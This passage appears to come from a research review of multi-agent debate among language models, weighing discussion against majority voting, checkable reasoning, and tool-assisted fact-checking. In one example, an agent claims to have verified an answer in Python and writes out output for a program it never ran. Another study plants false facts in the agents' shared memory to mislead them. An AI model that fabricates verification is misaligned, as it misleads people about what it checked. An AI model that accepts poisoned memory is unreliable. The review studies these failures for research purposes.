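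This rules out tie-breaking as the explanation, but the judge acted only on ties, which were 8.8% of the initial votes. The experiment did not test a judge that reads all four initial solutions on every question. Such a judge might have recovered many of the same correct minority answers with one extra call, whereas three rounds of discussion take twelve.

Discussion also left fewer alternative answers. Agents were unanimous on 66% of questions at the start, 92% after three rounds and 96% after five. The share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 79.3%. Discussion therefore recovered some outvoted right answers but eliminated others. It also reduced disagreement, which verification needs, according to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026).

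The wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Average final accuracy was 78.17% with the verification prompt and 78.10% with a prompt that only told agents to compare solutions and revise if needed.

Discussion did not always improve accuracy, even when someone in the group had the right answer. On MATH500, all four kinds of OLMo group started with 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom, but all four ended 0.3 to 1.7 points below their initial vote. They overturned more right majorities than they corrected wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, also showed no sustained gain over its initial vote.

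### How much a correct solution weighs

Zhao and colleagues extend the counting model from the previous section to describe what recovery requires. Each answer still gets one count for every agent that gives it, plus extra counts for the evidence in its favour. Suppose one agent is right, three share a wrong answer, and the reader has no prior preference. The right answer has 1 of the 4 counts, or 25%. If the agents' reasoning adds 2 counts to each side, belief in the right answer rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, but the wrong answer still leads. The right answer takes the lead only if its evidence exceeds the evidence for the wrong answer by more than 2 counts.

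They then tried to measure this evidence. For each model on GPQA and MMLU-Redux, they took 50 questions on which the initial answers included both right and wrong ones. They kept the question, one agent's first response and the candidate answers fixed, and changed only the peer messages that the agent read.

For agents that began with a wrong answer, they compared the effect of a peer's original correct solution with that of short messages that only endorsed the right answer. A typical correct solution had the effect of about two endorsements on GPQA and more than three on MMLU-Redux, so agents were doing more than counting peers. If each wrong answer had the effect of one endorsement, a single correct solution would lose to three wrong answers on GPQA but could win on MMLU-Redux. This would fit with discussion converting less of the headroom on GPQA, although wrong solutions also come with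 reasoning and probably have more effect than one endorsement.

Three endorsements of the right answer also raised the agents' average accuracy on these questions to 65.5%, from 32.5% after neutral messages. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, and OLMo's from 30% to 87%. But an agent that believed any endorsement would improve in the same way when the endorsements were right. OLMo responded much more than Qwen to these endorsements but gained less from ordinary discussion.

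A third experiment comes closer to testing *truth-sensitive revision*. Zhao and colleagues gave agents correct or wrong reasoning from peers, after removing every stated answer and reference to an option and matching the texts in length. They then measured the odds of a right answer, which are its probability divided by the total probability of the wrong answers. The natural logarithm of these odds was 2.0 to 5.5 higher after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning. A difference of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.5, enough to raise a probability from 30% to 76%.

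Reasoning can point to an answer without naming it, so an agent that followed any argument would show this difference too. The comparison with a neutral message is more informative, because correct reasoning moved agents towards the right answer by more than wrong reasoning moved them away from it, for both models on both question sets. We would expect this if agents' revisions were truth-sensitive. But these agents were right only 30% to 38% of the time after neutral messages, so wrong reasoning may have had less effect because it often supported an answer they already favoured. With 50 questions for each combination, the experiment is encouraging but inconclusive evidence that agents can tell good reasoning from bad.

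### A theorem in favour of discussion

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that discussion can produce more accurate answers than the initial vote. In their model, an agent tries to infer the right *concept*, or way to understand a question. For the sum 12 + 15 × 4 − 6 × 3, one concept is to multiply first and another is to work from left to right. An agent treats each peer's response as evidence about the concept and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one concept over another by how many times more likely the response is under the first.

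A persuasive minority can win under this rule. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a right and a wrong concept. Three peers each give a solution that is three times as probable under the wrong concept, and one peer gives a solution that is 50 times as probable under the right one. The odds become 50 to 27 in favour of the right concept, or 65%, even though three of the four peers are wrong. In the model of Choi and colleagues, where peers count equally and expected accuracy does not change, the three wrong peers would pull the agent towards their answer.

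Hu and colleagues assume that:

- for every agent, the right concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does
- the question is more probable under the right concept than under any other
- no agent rules out any concept from the start
- once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response depends on nothing else it has read, and the agents' responses are independent of one another
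- at least one initial response fits the right concept better than it fits any other

The last assumption resembles a requirement that the group contain a right answer, but a right answer may carry too little weight. If the correct solution in the example were only 10 times as probable under the right concept, it would still satisfy the assumption, but the odds would be 10 to 27 and the agent would give the right concept a probability of only 27%. Discussion has to win on average over many questions, which depends on how strongly correct solutions favor the right concept as well as how often they appear.

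These assumptions give good reason to expect a gain. An agent that knows how probable each response is under each concept can use all the information a vote uses and more, so on average it should do at least as well as an agent that only counts answers. But the assumptions already give the agent much of the ability in question, because recognising a correct minority mostly requires knowing how strongly a piece of reasoning supports an answer.

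The independence assumption is also hard to meet. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and agents in a discussion read one another's responses by design. If five agents repeat one mistake, and each response is three times as probable under the wrong concept as under the true one, treating the responses as independent gives odds of 243 to 1 against the truth. If the five responses amount to one, the odds should be 3 to 1. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which uses a similar model of concepts, notes that discussion can strengthen correct hypotheses when responses are diverse and entrench shared misconceptions when they are correlated. Trap questions violate the second assumption, because agents find the wrong reading of the question more natural.

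Hu and colleagues also report that discussion beat majority voting in their experiments, which used language models to judge other texts. The theorem explains how discussion could do better, but whether it does for a particular model and task depends on whether the model weighs reasoning correctly.

### Different models, more right answers

Copies of one model tend to miss the same questions, which limits how much discussion can improve accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and both are right on 55. Each is then the only one right on another 15, so at least one model has the right answer on 85 questions. If a coin toss settles the 30 questions where only one is right, the pair scores 55 + 15 = 70 on average, no better than either model alone. If discussion picks the right answer on 60% of those 30, the pair scores 73.

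A weaker partner makes this much harder. Suppose the second model is right on only 50 questions, 45 of which the first also gets right. At least one model is then right on 75 questions, 5 more than the stronger model alone. But the stronger model is right on 25 of the 30 questions that only one model gets right, so discussion has to pick the right answer on more than 83% of those 30 to beat the stronger model alone.

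In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of discussion among copies of a model, using four models, nine question sets and about six calls per question. No method significantly beat a single agent told to reason step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Self-consistency did better still. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat Du and colleagues' form of discussion on six of the seven question sets where a vote was possible. The exception was MATH, where discussion scored 75.4% and self-consistency 74.0%. After finding that discussion among copies did poorly, they tested the effect of mixing models.

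They then assigned each agent a model chosen at random from a set of different models. This improved all five discussion methods, as one would expect if mixing models supplies correct answers that copies of a single model would all have missed.

A mixed group also votes more accurately without discussion, so the fair comparison is between discussion and a vote over the same mixture. Zhao and colleagues' altered copies allow this comparison. Replacing 20 samples of Qwen with 20 answers from its variants raised the vote from 78.6% to 79.6%, with every question counted equally. Discussion among the four most accurate variants reached 80.7%, so about half of the total improvement came from variety. With OLMo, discussion added nothing, scoring 70.5% against 70.7% for the variants' vote.

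The most accurate individual models do not always make the most accurate group. On 278 of 300 held-out MATH500 questions, at least one of the four most accurate Qwen variants was initially right. The count was 283 for four variants picked with an answer key for complementary strengths, and 281 for four picked without a key, although one of those ranked only 181st in accuracy on the training questions. After five rounds of discussion, the group picked without a key was the most accurate of the three, at 92.0% compared with 90.7% for the four most accurate variants. These differences amount to only a few questions, but their direction is consistent with the equation.

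### Discussing only the uncertain questions

A group can also gain by discussing less. If every agent gives the same initial answer, there is no outvoted right answer to recover, so discussion can help only by producing an answer nobody had, and it can still do harm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents agreed at the start on about two thirds of questions. Discussing only the others would have saved most of the computation used for discussion without losing any chance to recover an outvoted right answer. The effect on accuracy would probably be smaller, since discussion is likely to overturn a right majority most often when some agent already disagrees.

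Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, decide whether to hold a discussion after only one agent has answered. The agent gives its answer, argues for an alternative, and states its confidence in each. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging and contrast, to estimate whether the answer is wrong but correctable, and starts a discussion if that is likely. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two question sets that they did not use for testing. Stated confidence alone was a poor trigger because the agent often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

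With Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussing every GSM8K problem corrected the single agent's answer on 19.1% of problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 14.0%, a net gain of 5.1 points. When the agents discussed only the 21.9% of problems that the classifier selected, those rates were 16.2% and 2.7% of all problems, and the net gain rose to 13.5 points.

| Question set | One agent | Vote of five | Discuss every question | Discuss selected questions |
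|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| MedQA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% |

GSM8K is an outlier. On the other five sets, three of which asked about images, selective discussion scored between 0.3 points below and 1.4 points above full discussion. The single agent's 71.3% on GSM8K is also suspiciously low, since the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% alone in Choi and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so some of the errors that discussion corrected may have been unfinished answers. The vote may also have been a weak baseline, because Fan and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's output by default. If they did so for the vote, its five samples would have been nearly identical.

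The saving in tokens is more consistent. Selective discussion used 1,025 tokens per question on GSM8K, 1,300 on MedQA and 1,010 on MMLU, about a third of what full discussion used.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* adds agents one at a time. A leader first answers alone. If the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer show enough uncertainty, a peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it; otherwise, the system stops. If the leader is still uncertain after revising, a second peer offers support, and a third may follow as an expert. On average, the procedure uses about 1.3 times as much compute as a single agent.

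The paper also proves a minimum gain over the leader's answer alone. The gain is at least the probability that the leader is uncertain, times the probability that a consulted peer then has a correct solution, times the improvement from reading that solution. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, a peer has a correct solution for half of those, and reading it raises the leader's accuracy by 20 points, then the gain is at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them has a correct solution. A leader that abandons correct answers under pressure would violate this assumption, and it is probably more likely to abandon them when it is uncertain.

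In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, He et al. trained a classifier to decide, at the end of the discussion, when a minority's answer should replace the majority's. The classifier intervened conservatively, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

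## Steps the agents can check for themselves

If the right answer is outvoted at first, it can win only if the agents that missed it can tell that it is right. Consider a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and a spy may do either. Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth. An agent argues that Olivia cannot be a knight because her statement is false whatever roles Violet and Rachel have. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so either both are telling the truth or neither is.

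A reader can confirm this argument from two sentences of the puzzle, without solving the rest. It is a *checkable claim*, meaning one that an agent can test by inspecting a step, running a procedure or consulting a source, without relying on who asserts it. The simplest checkable claim is a step that agents can inspect using only the text they already have.

A fluent argument that Olivia is a knight may change a reader's mind even if one of its steps is false. A reader can also take a statement of confidence or a good track record into account, but neither contains a step to check. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, a study of human participants, some participants learned that another person had answered nine earlier questions correctly and now answered A. That is a sensible reason to believe A, but it would have supported a wrong answer just as well.

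A question can have an answer key and still be one that agents cannot check for themselves. If the question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, an examiner can use the key to mark the answer, but an agent that does not remember the enzyme has no step to inspect.

### When one correct member is enough

Psychologists studied this property in human groups long before language models existed. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, called it *demonstrability* and gave four conditions for it:

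- the group agrees on a conceptual system, such as arithmetic
- the problem supplies enough information to reach a solution within that system
- members who got the answer wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right solution when someone proposes it
- members who got it right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it

Group tasks range from problems with a demonstrably right answer to matters of judgement, such as ethics or taste, which have no such answer. The more demonstrable the answer, the fewer correct members a group needs to settle on it. On mathematics problems one is usually enough, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". As *The more the merrier?* explains, a group may fail to converge on a right solution if the members who missed it cannot recognise it. On a question of judgement, a lone member has no proof to offer, so the group tends to follow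 its majority.

*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes studies in which the strength of a lone member's argument predicted whether the majority changed its mind, while the member's confidence and the mere mention of the right answer did not.

### Do language model agents meet the conditions?

Copies of one model share a conceptual system almost by definition, and different models mostly use the same rules of arithmetic and logic. Whether the agents have enough information depends on the question. A word problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but a question about a drug depends on facts that an agent may not have retained from training.

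Recognising a right solution is harder. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested agents on puzzles about knights, knaves and spies, including the one above. In the standard setup, three agents running different models each assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. The group's answer gave each character the role that most agents had chosen, and it counted as right only if every role was correct.

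| Characters in puzzle | Group before discussion | Group after discussion | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

These gains are much larger than the few points that discussion adds on most question sets, but the groups also started from an unusually poor vote. The vote was less accurate than the average agent, which can happen when two weak agents outvote a strong one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest reasoner's ability limits how well the group can perform, so a user who knew which model was strongest might have done as well by asking only that model.

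Discussion also took many more responses than a simple vote. With four characters, each agent responded about ten times, so a fair comparison would be a vote over about thirty answers, not three. A supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke any ties in the final vote, which may have added to the gain. Still, the average agent's accuracy roughly doubled, which second attempts alone seem unlikely to explain.

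How much an agent benefited from discussion depended on its ability to recognise a better argument. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved to the right role 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%, although all three had the same access to the puzzle's rules. In groups of only weak agents, changing the order of discussion, adding a second pass or showing confidence scores made almost no difference.

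The last condition is that agents with the right answer can demonstrate it. They can usually write out a derivation, but a weak reader may not benefit from a good one. On the eight-character puzzles, agents that received highly rated arguments from GPT-5-mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for agents that received them from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker agents could not judge the stronger model's reasoning, although the groups may have differed in other ways. It is hard to say what would count as motivation for an agent. Agents kept a right minority answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which could be conviction or just attachment to a first answer.

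Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments, and counted an agent as rational if it followed the sound ones. Rational agents were right more than 90% of the time and irrational agents mostly less than 55%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer as sound, so agents that follow those arguments will almost automatically be right.

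### What a critique has to achieve

The counting model gives a more exact way to say what checking must achieve. In the version from *Learning from Self-Debate*, an agent's private critique of what it reads also adds counts. As before, the agent's counts total S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n peers that are on average as likely to be right as it is. If its critique adds m counts, of which b on average go to the right answer, then

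expected new belief = p + (b − m × p) / (S + m + n)

The earlier agent has counts of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and its expected belief stays at 0.4 after it reads five peers. If its critique then adds five counts, three of them to the right answer on average, its expected belief rises to 0.4 + (3 − 2)/15 = 0.467.

A critique helps an agent if the share of its counts on the right answer is higher than the agent's current belief in that answer. In the example the share is 60%, which helps an agent with a belief of 0.4 but would lower a belief of 0.9 to 0.8. Agents that are already good at the task therefore need more reliable checking, even if the steps are easy to check.

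The gains also shrink as an agent's counts accumulate. If the critique in the example kept its advantage of one count, the first exchange would add 6.7 points, the second 4.0 and the third 2.9. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. The paper predicts that accuracy will peak early and then fall, which happened on three of its four mathematics sets.

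The theorem doesn't require the improvement to come from the peers. An agent that improved by rereading its own work would also satisfy it.

### Training a model to compare solutions

*Learning from Self-Debate* also trained models to produce better critiques. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote eight solutions. The researchers then showed the model two of these and had it write a new one. In the version that worked best, one of the two gave the model's most frequent answer and the other its second most frequent, in random order. The training rewarded right answers both before and after this comparison. The researchers also trained a baseline model on the same set of problems without the comparison.

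The test used groups of five agents and a single exchange. The figures are averages over MATH500, one problem set from the AMC competition, and two from AIME, a harder competition.

| Model | Training | Initial vote | After discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | with comparison | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
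| Qwen3-4B | with comparison | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | with comparison | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

The comparison training made revisions more truth-sensitive. With Qwen3-4B, the share of agents that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. A shorter run that used less training than the baseline still produced a gain of 4.0 points, so extra computation does not explain the effect. Instructing agents to verify the solutions they read was no substitute for the training. With that instruction, discussion lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 0.7 points and raised the trained model's by 3.7.

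The agents' written critiques improved less clearly. A judge model scored their correctness at 0.78 out of 3 with ordinary training and 0.88 with comparison training, while their specificity rose from 0.69 to 0.91 out of 2. The judge may have scored harshly, or the agents may have revised well for reasons they left out of their critiques.

Discussion also had an advantage over the vote in this comparison, because it produced ten answers per question and the vote used five. The paper separately reports votes from the trained Qwen3-8B with 4 samples per question on MATH500 and 32 on the other sets. These averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for discussion. Thirty-two samples are more than three times what discussion produced, and the two tests used different software, so this doesn't show that voting is more accurate when both methods produce the same number of answers. But it leaves open whether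 the trained model's calls are better used for discussion or for fresh samples.

Outside mathematics, most of the gain disappeared. On four sets of commonsense, preference and medical questions, discussion lowered the vote's accuracy by 1.2 points with ordinary training and raised it by 0.2 points with comparison training. On news summaries, one exchange lowered the trained model's score for word overlap with a reference summary from 36.0 to 34.7, and a second lowered it to 32.9. These results are consistent with discussion needing checkable steps, but the training used only mathematics, so the models may not have learned to compare other kinds of answer.

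### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tested two ways to improve discussion, neither of which makes the steps easier to check. One draws ten initial answers and starts the discussion from five, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. The paper proves that this selection cannot lower the chance of success if having more distinct answers never makes success less likely.

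That condition may not hold. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the right answer, 54, and the other three give 306, 64 and 236. Five samples drawn at random would contain a majority for 54 about 92% of the time. The most varied five contain all four answers, so only two agents start with 54. Selecting for variety guarantees that the right answer is present but discards the evidence that most samples gave it. Agents then have to recognise it from the reasoning, which should be easier when they can check the steps.

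The selection raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen figures are odd because its groups gained only 0.16 distinct answers per question, so nearly three quarters of the added answers would have to be right. Discussion from these varied answers beat a vote of five on formal logic, by 3.9 points with Qwen and 1.6 with Llama. On the full MMLU, it lost to the vote by 2.1 and 2.4 points, even though it drew twice as many initial answers. Without the selection, the number of distinct starting answers barely correlated with the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

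In the other method, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper proves that giving confident answers more weight raises expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are more often right. Suppose the earlier agent, with counts of 2 and 3, has five peers, two of which are right. If each right peer adds 0.8 counts and each wrong peer adds 0.4, the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.4 to 3.6/7.8 = 0.46. If the wrong peers are the confident ones, the weights are reversed and its belief falls to 2.8/8.2 = 0.34.

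Stated confidence can therefore substitute for checking, but how well this works depends on how well the sender can judge its own work. Language models are often very confident in wrong answers, so the researchers trained their agents to match confidence to accuracy and to take account of their peers' confidence. These agents did better in 15 of 16 comparisons with agents trained only to pick the best answer, although by less than a point in six of them. Both groups started from varied answers. Just showing agents one another's confidence scores may achieve little. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, doing so had an estimated effect of 2.3 points on the share of roles the agents got right, which was not statistically significant.

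### Product photographs, medical facts and moral blame

Many questions are only partly checkable. In *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), agents inferred product attributes, such as the heel height of a shoe, from a photograph and a title. If a peer says the toe is pointed, an agent can check the picture again. It can check less in the picture when the question is which season a decoration suits.

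The study used 1,610 products and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same number of calls for voting and discussion. One answer was right 85.7% of the time, a vote of ten was right 86.7% of the time, and two agents over five rounds, counting their initial answers as a round, scored 87.9%. That last figure overstates the lead. Another table in the paper gives 86.8% for the same two agents and five rounds, and 87.9% is what results from combining the best round for each product category. At a matched budget, then, discussion led by 0.1 points, or about two products. (The category scores in that table average 87.2%, which would make it about eight.)

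Two agents that exchanged answers only once did better, scoring 87.4% with four calls. This was the best of several settings, but it suggests that a short exchange can help more than extra votes. Longer discussion did not help, and from the third round onwards, GPT-4o's revisions worsened more answers than they improved. When GPT-4o discussed products with a weaker Llama model, the Llama agent improved, but GPT-4o often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

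Agents have less to check when a question depends on recalled facts. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* tested a council of AI models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. On the 72 questions that led to a discussion, the council never agreed on the right answer if every member had started with a wrong one. Du and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could solve a sum that all three had initially got wrong. Agents can redo a sum, but they cannot derive a fact that none of them remembers. The council results are limited evidence for this, though, because at least one member had started with the right answer on most of the 72 questions.

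A direct comparison between logic and medicine supports this. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, ordinary discussion beat the vote on formal logic by 2.3 points with Qwen and 1.2 with Llama, but lost to it on professional medicine by 7.2 and 3.7. The leads on logic amount to only a few questions, though. Choi and colleagues, however, found discussion slightly ahead on professional medicine with the same Qwen model, so the medical result may depend on details of the setup.

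Moral questions don't even have an agreed system for deciding what is right. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who was at fault. They chose the conflicts on which members disagreed most. Pairs of models gave their verdicts at the same time and, if they disagreed, exchanged explanations and tried again, for up to four rounds in total.

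GPT-4.1 rarely revised its opening verdict, doing so on 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models revised theirs on 28% to 41% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement on about 290 dilemmas where they had first disagreed. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six dilemmas, so nearly all of those agreements were on its opening verdict.

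GPT-4.1 was much more easily swayed when the models spoke in turn and later speakers could see the verdicts already given in that round. In this setup, both GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly to earlier verdicts, and the speaking order affected the outcome. The dilemmas were the same in both setups, so GPT-4.1's apparent firmness in the other setup was partly due to the protocol. Without an answer key, we can't tell which setup gave better verdicts. The models cited more similar values as they came to agree, but a model that was conforming to its peer's verdict could also have copied its reasons.

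### Checkable steps that nobody checks

Being able to check each step is not enough to make discussion useful. Agents can redo all the steps in an arithmetic problem, yet Choi and colleagues found that discussion made them much less accurate at arithmetic. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Qwen agents scored 84.7% on GSM8K with ordinary discussion and 90.8% with the vote.

Agents may not check a step even when they can. *Learning from Self-Debate* gives an example from MATH500, in which five agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k). Most of them started with the right answer, 2k + 2. One agent went on to give the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer, though the question had not asked for it. In later rounds, other agents began giving the coefficient too. They could have caught the mistake by rereading the original question.

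The paper suggests that long wrong solutions can dominate what agents read. On MATH500, wrong initial answers averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. But hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong, so length may not be what misleads the agents. Another possible explanation, based on the critique formula, is that these agents were already right on more than 80% of MATH500 problems, so their critiques had to be more reliable than that to help.

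If every failure of discussion on a checkable task is taken to show that the agents did not check, the theory is circular and no result could count against it. It needs evidence about checking that does not depend on whether the discussion succeeded. The training experiment partly provides this, because it taught the agents to compare conflicting solutions and kept the test problems the same. After the training, discussion with Qwen3-8B went from slightly harmful to clearly helpful. However, the training also improved the initial answers, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of checking.

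Better checking did not always make the group's vote more accurate. On MATH500, discussion made the average trained Qwen3-4B agent 1.2 points more accurate but lowered the vote's accuracy by 1.1 points, probably because the agents' remaining errors had become more alike.

Written checks can also be misleading. In the algebra example, one agent with the right answer claimed to confirm it in Python and wrote out a short program and its output. The agents apparently could not run code, so the agent wrote the output without running the program.

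## Tools and evidence from outside the discussion

Agents cannot settle a question of geology by rereading it, as they can with a logic puzzle. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe three agents that discussed which of two answers about tektites was better. Tektites are glassy stones that form when a meteorite impact melts rock and throws it out. According to one answer, the Chicxulub impact about 66 million years ago produced tektites, and people have found them in Mexico. The first agent to speak said there was no scientific evidence for this, although geologists widely link Chicxulub to tektites. The other two agents accepted the objection, nobody questioned it in the second round, and the group chose the worse answer.

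Alice also made a mistake that the others could have caught by reading closely. It rejected a date of 0.8 million years for another group of tektites, then dated the same group to 0.75 to 0.8 million years. To check the claim about Chicxulub, however, an agent had to remember the geology or look it up, and these agents had nothing to consult.

Feng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They also measured how often a judge's verdict on two answers changed when the answers swapped places. With Qwen3-4B, discussion raised that rate from 12.9% to 33.4% on pairs of clearly different quality. With the larger Qwen3-30B, discussion also raised the rate on those pairs but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% on closely matched ones. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so these figures are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

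### What a pass or a fail establishes

An *external check* is a result from outside the agents' own text, such as the output of a program or the contents of a document. A search for Chicxulub tektites would have given Bob and Carol evidence to weigh against Alice's confidence. Some checks provide stronger evidence than others, and passing a check can be much stronger or weaker evidence than failing it.

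| Check | A pass establishes | A fail establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | This proof does not work, though the statement may be true | The formal statement may differ from the original question |
| Program run | This program gives this output on this input | This program does not run here as written | The program may compute the wrong quantity |
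| Partial test suite | The program is right on the inputs tested | The program is wrong on some input, if the test is right | Untested inputs can hide errors, and faulty tests reject good programs |
| Retrieved document | Some source supports the claim | Some source contradicts it, or the search found nothing | The source may be false, out of date or about something else |

Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing it whenever it finds a larger number. The program passes a test on the list 3, 8, 5 and another on 2, 9, but on −4, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. Tests on lists of positive numbers can't reveal this error, however many the program passes, but a single test on a list of negative numbers does.

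A proof that passes a proof checker covers every input, but someone still has to translate the question into formal language. An agent asked to prove a claim about all whole numbers might state it only for positive ones. The checker would then accept a correct proof of an easier claim.

Documents are the weakest of the four, because neither agreement nor disagreement with a source settles whether a claim is true. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, planted false facts in a memory that discussing agents shared. They tried to filter these out by scoring how well each fact was grounded in what the memory already held. The planted falsehoods always named things already in the memory, but only 53% of the right answers did, so the score ranked the falsehoods above true facts that mentioned something new. Showing the agents all the conflicting facts,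 instead of only the top-ranked one, cut the number of successful planted falsehoods from 22 to 7 out of 122. So agents can make some use of conflicting evidence, although the experiment varied what they saw and not whether they discussed it.

### Crediting the tools or the discussion

If agents with tools discuss a question and do better than a single agent without tools, the tools may deserve all the credit. Separating the two effects takes four measurements. Here is an invented example:

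| | Independent agents | Agents in discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 60% | 62% |
| With tools | 75% | 76% |

Comparing only the first and last cells would show a gain of 16 points for the system with both tools and discussion, but tools alone account for 15 of them. If both systems used discussion and only one had tools, the difference would be 14 points, and the comparison would not measure the effect of discussion.

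If discussion helps mainly when agents can check the claims they dispute, it should add more with tools than without them. In the example, it adds 1 point with tools and 2 points without them, so the example counts against the idea, even though the system with both discussion and tools has the best score.

The columns must also allow the same number of model calls and the same number of searches or program runs. There should be several independent agents, with their answers combined by a vote or by the check itself, because comparing a whole discussion with one answer would repeat an old mistake.

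### Tool-MAD

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, built a discussion system for checking factual claims. Two agents have different tools: one searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Each agent writes a search query from the claim alone, reads the three best documents, and concludes that they support the claim, refute it, or contain too little information.
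2. Each agent then reads the other's answer, may rewrite its query, retrieves three documents again, and answers again.
3. After every round, a language model scores both answers for *faithfulness*, the share of their statements that follow from the retrieved documents, and for how directly they address the claim.
4. The discussion ends early if the agents agree and both answers score well enough. Otherwise, after three rounds, a judge agent reads everything, including the scores, and decides.

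The main test used 200 claims from each of four sets. The claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS come from Wikipedia, and those in FAVIQ and AVERITEC come from real-world sources. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets and sorts the methods by what their agents could do. ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, and in this test it searched the Wikipedia collection. MAD is an earlier discussion method without tools, and MADKE retrieves documents once, before the discussion begins.

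| Method | Tools | Discussion | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | no | no | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Model told to reason step by step | no | no | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| MAD | no | yes | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| ReAct | yes | no | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| MADKE | yes | yes | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | yes | yes | 71.0% | 74.0% |

The results appear to cover agents with and without tools, each with and without discussion, and to show that discussion helps much more when agents have tools. With GPT-4o-mini, discussion adds 3.4 points over step-by-step reasoning when agents have no tools and 27 points when they do.

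The ReAct baseline is the weak point in this comparison. Access to Wikipedia made GPT-4o-mini less accurate than it was with no tools. On FEVEROUS it scored 24%, when picking one of the three verdicts at random would score 33%. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant and incomplete documents, but Tool-MAD's Wikipedia agent searched the same collection. ReAct also had one agent and one source, while Tool-MAD had two of each and a judge. A much fairer baseline would have been the same two agents working separately, with the same number of searches and the same judge at the end, but the paper doesn't report one.

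Another experiment kept the discussion but varied the agents' tools. Averaged over the four sets, two agents without tools scored 51.8%, two web searchers 62.9%, two Wikipedia searchers 63.3%, and one of each 71.0%. The mixed pair therefore scored about 19 points higher than the pair without tools, and roughly 8 of those points came from having two different sources (see the next section).

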